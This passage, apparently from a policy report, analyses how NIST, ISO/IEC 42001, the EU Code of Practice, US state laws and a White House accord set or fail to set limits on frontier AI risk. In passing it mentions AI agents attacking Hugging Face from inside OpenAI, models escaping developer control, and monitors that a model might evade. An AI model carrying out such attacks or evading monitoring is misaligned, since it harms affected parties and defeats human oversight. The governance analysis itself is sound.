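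Suppose the red team finds that the safeguards would stop 80% of the added attacks. The residual risk is then 0.08 × 0.2, or 0.016 attacks a year, which is above the tolerance, so the model fails Measure 2.6. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer needs a plan for treating the risk, and the responsible managers have to approve both the plan and any residual risk. The developer improves its safeguards and repeats the test. The safeguards now stop 90% of the added attacks, and the residual risk falls to 0.008 attacks a year.

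The model now appears to pass only on the lower estimate of how much it helps attackers. On the higher estimate, it would add 0.18 attacks a year without safeguards, and the residual risk would be 0.018. Neither the NIST framework nor the ISO standards specify which estimate to use. But NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results, so a careful record would include both figures and explain why the developer relied on one. If the developer could not justify the lower estimate, it would have to strengthen the safeguards again or withhold the model.

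If the developer goes ahead, it records the decision under Manage 1.1 and describes the residual risk to downstream developers and users under Manage 1.4. It also needs a monitoring plan (Manage 4.1) and a named person who can shut the system down (Manage 2.4). The ISO file would contain a deployment plan, technical documentation, event logs and a procedure for reporting incidents. Later, an internal audit would check whether staff had followed the company's procedures, and senior managers would review the findings.

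If the managers had responded to the first test by raising the tolerance to 0.02, both files would look just as complete. The residual risk of 0.016 would have been acceptable, and the developer could have released the model without improving anything. Neither NIST nor ISO sets the tolerance or forbids a company to change it. An outsider could discover the change only by comparing the current tolerance with the one recorded before testing, so the developer should keep every earlier version with its date and let assessors see them.

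### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO writes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's policies, interview staff and examine a sample of records. If the management system meets the requirements, the company receives a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

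A certificate is evidence that the company has working procedures for assessing AI risks, assigning responsibility, auditing itself and correcting failures. A company without these procedures is unlikely to manage a dangerous model well. An outsider has also checked them, whereas a company can claim to follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894 without anyone confirming it. If the developer in the example had released its model at 0.016 with a tolerance of 0.01 and no approval from its managers, a good auditor who looked at that release should have noticed.

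A certificate shows that a company assesses risks, records its decisions and reviews them. It does not show that a model is safe, mainly because the company chooses how much risk its procedures allow. Two AI developers could both be certified even if one accepts a hundred times as much risk as the other.

Auditors checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to test its model. They can confirm that the company carried out a red-team exercise and acted on the report without knowing whether the red team was any good. Judging that would take skills more like those of METR or the UK AI Security Institute. The standard also gives auditors little help with frontier models, since Ziosi and colleagues class it among those that mainly address narrower AI systems.

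Each certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope. A developer could certify the part of the business that sells access to its models and leave out the research group that trains them. Even within the scope, a company can exclude controls if it justifies doing so. It lists these choices in a document called a statement of applicability, which customers don't automatically see.

Timing also limits the evidence a certificate provides. A developer that releases a model every three months would release about twelve during the life of one certificate, and most of those models would not have existed at the time of the main audit. The certificate is meant to cover the process that produces each new model, so this isn't a flaw in the standard, but customers can't use the certificate to learn how the latest model behaves.

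A hospital considering a certified company's model should ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability and the name of the certification body, and check that the body follows ISO/IEC 42006. It should also ask for the company's risk criteria and for test results on the exact version it plans to use. The certificate alone shows that the company has a process for deciding what is safe enough, but not what it decided.

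## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Neither NIST nor ISO limits how much risk a developer may accept, which leaves the law as the place to look for one. By December 2026, the main rules for frontier developers came from the European Union, three American states, and an accord between the White House and six companies. The table compares whether each requires developers to state a threshold and have an outsider check their work, and what can happen if they don't comply.

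| Instrument | Start | Stated threshold | Outside check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Measurable tiers for at least four kinds of risk | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Fines, restrictions or a recall under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The company describes its own | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
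| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company describes its own | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | The company describes its own | Annual audit | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, first deadlines 31 December | None | External auditor or evaluator | None announced |

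### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice offers one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

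The Code's rules on thresholds are in its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Under Commitment 4, a developer must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must also justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

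Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A policy like Anthropic's, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, or OpenAI's, which has none for manipulation, would not meet this requirement by itself.

The developer must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but it can do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". A developer could therefore comply without giving a maximum probability for a catastrophe, the figure Koessler and colleagues want companies to start from. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

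If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before continuing with development, release or use. This is stricter than Google's policy, in which most of the conditions apply only to release.

The Code also makes it harder to change a limit quietly. In the earlier example about chemical attacks, the managers could respond to a bad test result by doubling their tolerance. Under the Code, they would have to record how and why they had changed their framework, then send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code doesn't forbid such a change, but the regulator could ask why the managers now accept a risk they had recently considered too high.

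Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires developers to test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators must get enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test, including designing the tests and analysing the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days, but had built the network beforehand.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. This exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models, but it is a test of marginal risk, and its baseline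 can move. If a developer compared each release with the previous one, small increases could add up, as they did in the earlier example of ten releases.

The other exemption applies if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. But evaluators who need confidential information count as qualified only if they agree to protect it, so a developer that proposes very restrictive terms might find that no suitable evaluator accepts them.

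After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A developer normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), which is less than half the usual 90 days in coordinated disclosure. These protections resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they cover only the evaluators a company selects.

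The AI Act's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. By December 2026, it had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how strictly it will interpret words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

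Much depends on whether the Commission has enough specialists to challenge a company's reasoning. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and hire much faster. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold. If the threshold doesn't change, staff could spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

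Under the AI Act, the Code is a stopgap until Europe has a harmonised standard for these models. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Such a standard could set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### What the state laws count as a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, because a frontier developer will want to operate in all three states.

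Most of the requirements apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure (Wilson Sonsini), and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this might require another law.

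The laws address "catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. California's threshold is the same number of people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

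These definitions don't match the ones companies use. An attack that killed 200 people with a model's help could be a catastrophe under the state laws, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A developer that copied OpenAI's definition into its legal paperwork would leave out harms that the law covers. However, most of the cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues estimated would not count under the state laws, because no single incident would be large enough.

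California's law also includes a form of marginal risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it exempts risks from information that a model provides in much the same form as a public source. This exemption follows the library argument from earlier and is sensible for a single fact. It works less well for a model that collects scattered facts and corrects a user's mistakes, although a court could decide that such help is not in "substantially the same form" as the sources.

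### What the state laws require

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This reporting requirement is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, not in a product.

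Because the company must follow its framework, breaking a published promise can be illegal. This could matter for OpenAI's handling of Astra, where it was debatable whether OpenAI had obeyed its own rule about halting development. But OpenAI had published a separate document on legal compliance in May, so a court might first have to decide which document set OpenAI's legal obligations.

SB 53 doesn't require a third party to check any of this. A developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it can apparently comply by describing very little. Charnock and colleagues quote existing company policies, in which Anthropic and Google promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

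The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the state few ways to discover a violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it predicts that enforcement will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but employees can report only what they notice, and they may miss a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

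New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither law requires an annual outside audit.

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and an annual independent audit begin a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. The delay also means that models released in 2027 will come out before the audit requirement applies.

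The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks, and therefore whether it followed the limits it wrote for itself. If a developer set a very permissive threshold and obeyed it, the auditor could have no violation to report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification, but the auditor will verify only compliance and won't assess safety. The developer also hires the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in voluntary assessments.

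Still, a compliance audit could catch some serious failures, such as a safety check that the framework promises but staff don't carry out. The law sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so customers should learn more than they would from an ISO certificate.

The American states' penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $600 million. Repeated violations would increase the total fines in the American states, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

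Private lawsuits could cost more. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the company broke a Californian law on computer access. Lawsuits like this don't require the company to have stated a risk threshold, but they usually come after the harm.

### The White House accord

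On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, give an internal team the power to make sure the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator check it, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

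The accord is voluntary. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts when an American company breaks a public promise to consumers.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, which originally had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

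These deadlines are awkward because the auditor may arrive a month before the standards it is supposed to check. That could help if the auditor can comment on the standards while the company is writing them. But the companies write the standards themselves, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. The accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which is a much broader task. An auditor who only assesses controls could confirm that an alarm works without testing whether a model could evade it. The published commitments don't define independence, guarantee access to systems or staff, or require companies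 to publish the results, all of which the AI Evaluator Forum considers minimum conditions.

The accord contains no risk or capability threshold, so a company could have all four layers in place and release a model that its own auditor considered too dangerous without breaking its terms. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, nor has any Chinese developer.

Even so, the accord could change what some companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside assessors, but METR's company-specific assessments in 2026 didn't cover Google or Meta. If those two companies hire capable auditors and let them publish, outsiders will learn things they currently can't, but the accord requires much less openness than that.

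### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic and then called for legislation that would go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside frontier companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

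David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that large companies can keep out smaller ones. The worry has some basis, because compliance costs don't fall in proportion to a company's size. An audit that cost $5 million would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025% at one earning $20 billion.

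The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give their rivals time to catch up. Placing evaluators inside Anthropic would also expose it to scrutiny. Mandatory testing could favour the largest companies, though lawmakers could exempt smaller ones, as the states have done. A small company with a dangerous model would then escape the rules.

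Regulatory capture would be a more serious danger if officials settled the details. If the leading companies wrote the tests, chose the evaluators and supplied most of the government's expert advisers, they could end up with rules that suited them even if the law looked strict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that measure what assessors want is still notoriously difficult. This makes capture more likely, because a government that can't design its own tests may have to use the companies' tests.

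Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Duball describes it as at an impasse and reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### Whether any of them sets the limit

The state laws specify how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, but they set no maximum probability for one. They require companies to address "material" risks, a legal term with no number attached, but don't use that term to define which risks a company must refuse to take. Under these laws, a developer could identify a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, describe its safeguards accurately and release the model.

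SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, came closer to setting a limit on risk from outside the company. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard isn't numerical either, but a court would have had the final say on what "unreasonable" meant, and a company could not have changed the standard by rewriting its own policy.

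Punishing companies for breaking their own limits also gives them a reason to keep those limits vague. Suppose one developer promises that its safeguards will stop 87.5% of the attacks its model would add, and another promises to "sufficiently minimize" them. If the first developer's safeguards stop 85% in tests, it has clearly broken its promise. The second developer could still plausibly argue that it kept its promise even if its safeguards stopped only 60%. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring measurable thresholds, as the EU Code does.

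A company can also loosen its limits. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no one has to approve those reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did.

The EU has the best chance of setting a risk limit in practice, because the Commission can decide that a company's criteria for acceptable risk are inadequate. If it rejected one developer's limit as too high, other developers would probably use that decision as a guide when setting their own limits. This would resemble British nuclear regulation, except that the British regulator also publishes figures.

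No regulator in the EU or the United States has yet limited the combined risk from all developers. The Code requires each company to judge only the "overall systemic risk" from its own model, so it does not solve the problem in the earlier example of five developers.
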